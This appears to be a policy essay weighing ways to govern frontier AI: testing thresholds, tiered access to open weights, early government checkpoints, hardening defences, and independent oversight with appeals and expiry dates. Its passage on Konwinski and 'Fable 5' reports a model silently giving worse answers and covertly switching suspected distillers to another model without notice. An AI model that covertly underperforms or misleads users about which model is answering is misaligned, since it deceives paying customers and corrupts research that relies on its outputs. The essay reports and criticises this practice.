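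The most common objection is that testing rules would favour large companies. Mishcon de Reya describes the suspicion that Anthropic is citing safety and China to justify costs that only big laboratories can afford. If the tests cost $2 million, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, but 20% to the cost of one that takes $10 million.

Amodei proposes exempting less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure but that AI laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone. The threshold will also be hard to keep at the right level. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost about $11 million in two years. A fixed threshold would then cover much smaller developers. Raising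 it would exempt them, but also exempt models that had been dangerous enough to test two years earlier.

Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, with even the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its release, so they can sometimes test a foreign model in time, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights. The Trump administration's voluntary tests exclude open-weight models.

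Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies". If a developer could train dangerous knowledge into a separate part of a model, it might publish the rest even if the whole model failed a test.

### Tiered rules for open weights

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access under which most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a model crosses a danger threshold but is valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system, without receiving the weights.

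A single leak permanently ends the restriction on a restricted download. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating online. The risk of a leak grows with the number of users, even if each one is very trustworthy. If 1,000 researchers each had a one in 1,000 chance of losing or leaking their copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A sandbox is safer, but it gives researchers less freedom, and the developer has to pay for the computers and monitoring.

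Licences don't solve this. *Beyond the Binary* points to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

Each company now sets its own thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that risk, so the models may not have been equally risky. Still, nobody outside the companies had set a common standard for them. Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would develop thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

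It also admits that future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Happe and colleagues generally favour open weights, but they already recommend keeping models with offensive hacking abilities closed and verifying every user's identity. That exception could come to cover a great many models, because any model that is good at programming is likely to be good at finding security flaws.

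### Early copies for the government

Zuckerberg wants the government to receive checkpoints, which are copies of an unfinished model saved during training. Officials could use them to start searching the software that runs power grids for flaws months before the finished model came out. Early access would suit open weights particularly well, since it doesn't require any control over the model after release.

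Early government access wouldn't stop any attacker from getting the model, so its benefit would depend on how well the government used its head start. If a model learned most of its hacking skill in the last weeks of training, an early checkpoint would miss many of the flaws that the finished model could find. Private companies run many of the most important systems, and they would benefit only if officials shared what they learned. Each extra copy of the model would also give foreign spies another chance to steal it.

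The government might also prefer to keep some flaws secret for its own hackers to use, as the National Security Agency did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. A checkpoint agreement could require officials to report each flaw to the software's maker by a deadline. Without such a rule, Zuckerberg's plan would give a few agencies months of exclusive use of the best models, even though it is meant to spread power.

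### Controls on materials and stronger defences

The remaining approach is to make attacks harder no matter which model the attacker has. Mishcon de Reya compares this to encryption, where engineers assume an attacker knows the method and design the system to stay secure anyway.

For software, the Stimson Center recommends fixing flaws faster, spending more where fixes are falling behind, and using tools that recognise a break-in by its behaviour, even if it uses an unknown flaw. Programmers can also delete old code, since nobody can exploit a flaw in code that is gone. Happe and colleagues cite the Linux kernel's maintainers, who removed 138,000 lines of outdated networking code in April 2026.

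Often there are too few people to deal with reported flaws. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because poor AI-written reports overwhelmed them. The reports have since improved, and the maintainers spend hours each day on good ones. Happe and colleagues conclude that free software projects need money and practical help to cope. Paying someone to help fix known flaws would help these maintainers more than giving them a better model for finding flaws.

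Governments can require companies that make DNA to check what customers order. Such a rule can fail if one supplier doesn't check, and it may burden small laboratories and hobbyists. It still needs a gatekeeper to decide who may buy dangerous materials, but the gatekeeper would control only a few hazardous products, and students could still ask a model about biology.

All of this can be done alongside limits on models. Repairing hospitals' computers may take years, and a six-month restriction could protect some of them in the meantime.

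### The case against gatekeepers

In a June article, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, argues that the reaction to Mythos made restriction the centre of AI policy, even though restriction could only be temporary. The article cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months, and it predicted an open model with Mythos's abilities within a year. Anthropic's researchers thought attackers had something similar by August, though other estimates put GLM-5.3 further behind. The article also argues that while restrictions last, a few companies and agencies gain the power to decide who may use AI and which questions it will answer.

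The events of June strengthened this argument. The export controls came after the administration's public fight with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so the Stimson Center finds it reasonable to worry that officials could use safety rules to punish companies they dislike. Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut them off without notice. Some may turn to Chinese models, which would reduce American influence without making anyone safer.

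The article's other complaint is that restriction draws money and attention away from hardening systems. While officials worked on controlling models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the American cyber security agency. That is a good reason to criticise the administration's priorities, but it doesn't show that restricting Mythos caused the cut. Keeping a model from the public costs the government little. Project Glasswing combined restriction with hardening by giving its members the model so they could repair their software. The Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it objects to making restriction a lasting policy.

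Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned with who makes the decision. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he recalls a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using its model to train competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks that a company that controls the frontier starts to see itself as the technology's governor. In his view, the trouble was that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make", not that it chose badly.

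He doesn't name the product, but the details match Fable 5. When Fable's safeguards detected a risky question about hacking or biology, they switched the user to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice. They also switched users when they detected possible distillation, but without a notice. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation safeguards visible on 11 June, two days after the release. It kept the safeguards in place, so Anthropic still decided who could do what with the model.

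The hidden switch could have damaged honest research, because a scientist comparing several models might have published Opus 4.8's answers as Fable's. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since someone who sees a warning while copying a model can open another account and try again. It could also argue that a copied model might have Fable's abilities without its safeguards. Both arguments support restricting distillation, but they are weak grounds for misleading paying customers about which model they are using.

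Konwinski also wants a "research commons" with enough computing power, staff and access to the best models for scientists to work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He compares it to the internet's open protocols, which let people build companies without asking permission. The comparison is weaker for dangerous abilities, because he accepts that AI might help someone make a pathogen, and an open protocol for web pages doesn't. A commons with frontier models would be another gatekeeper, because it would have to decide whom to admit and what they could take away, but it would have less to gain than a private laboratory from keeping rivals out.

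### Outside control, appeals and expiry dates

People who distrust gatekeepers can still ask for rules that limit them, even if some gatekeeping is unavoidable. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, observe that when laboratories invite outside researchers to test a model, the laboratories still decide which researchers get access, what they may study and how much they may publish. Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions that are independent of the AI companies and whose staff understand how frontier models work. They compare this to medicine, where a company develops a drug but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether the company may sell it.

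Asawa and Gonzalez propose funding these institutions with money from governments, philanthropists and the AI industry. Industry money is a risk, because a body that relies on OpenAI's funding might hesitate to overrule OpenAI. They want guaranteed long-term support because they recognise that several frontier laboratories began with similar public aims and changed when they needed more money.

An outside body could publish the conditions for vetted access and check whether a developer applies them equally to customers and competitors. The appeals panel's objections to encryption licensing in the *Bernstein* case suggest other protections applicants might need. The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, but a law or contract could require a developer to give reasons, decide within a set time and allow an appeal to someone it doesn't employ. Emergencies would need a faster route,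 so security teams would have to qualify before an attack. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't have waited two weeks for an appeal while intruders were in its network.

Broad legal definitions can also shut out defenders. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added hacking software to their list of controlled exports. According to Happe and colleagues, security researchers found that the controls obstructed routine work, such as telling a foreign company about a flaw. The United States declined to implement the original version, and negotiators later narrowed it. Happe and colleagues want any new rules to exempt research explicitly, and they want security specialists to help write them.

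Restrictions could also expire. Asawa and Gonzalez mention patents, which protect an inventor for a limited time in return for publishing the invention. Similarly, limits on a model's hacking functions could end after six months unless the developer showed an outside body that no open-weight model could do the same things. Open-weight models' measured lags of roughly four to eight months suggest that many restrictions would have lost much of their value by then. If wider hosted access led to a wave of attacks, the developer could restrict access again.

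A fixed date would be much more dangerous for weights or for help with pathogens, where one mistaken release could do permanent harm. In those cases, the end of the period could trigger a new review instead of automatic access. The reviewers would also need some independence from the government, since a White House order in June led every customer to lose both models.
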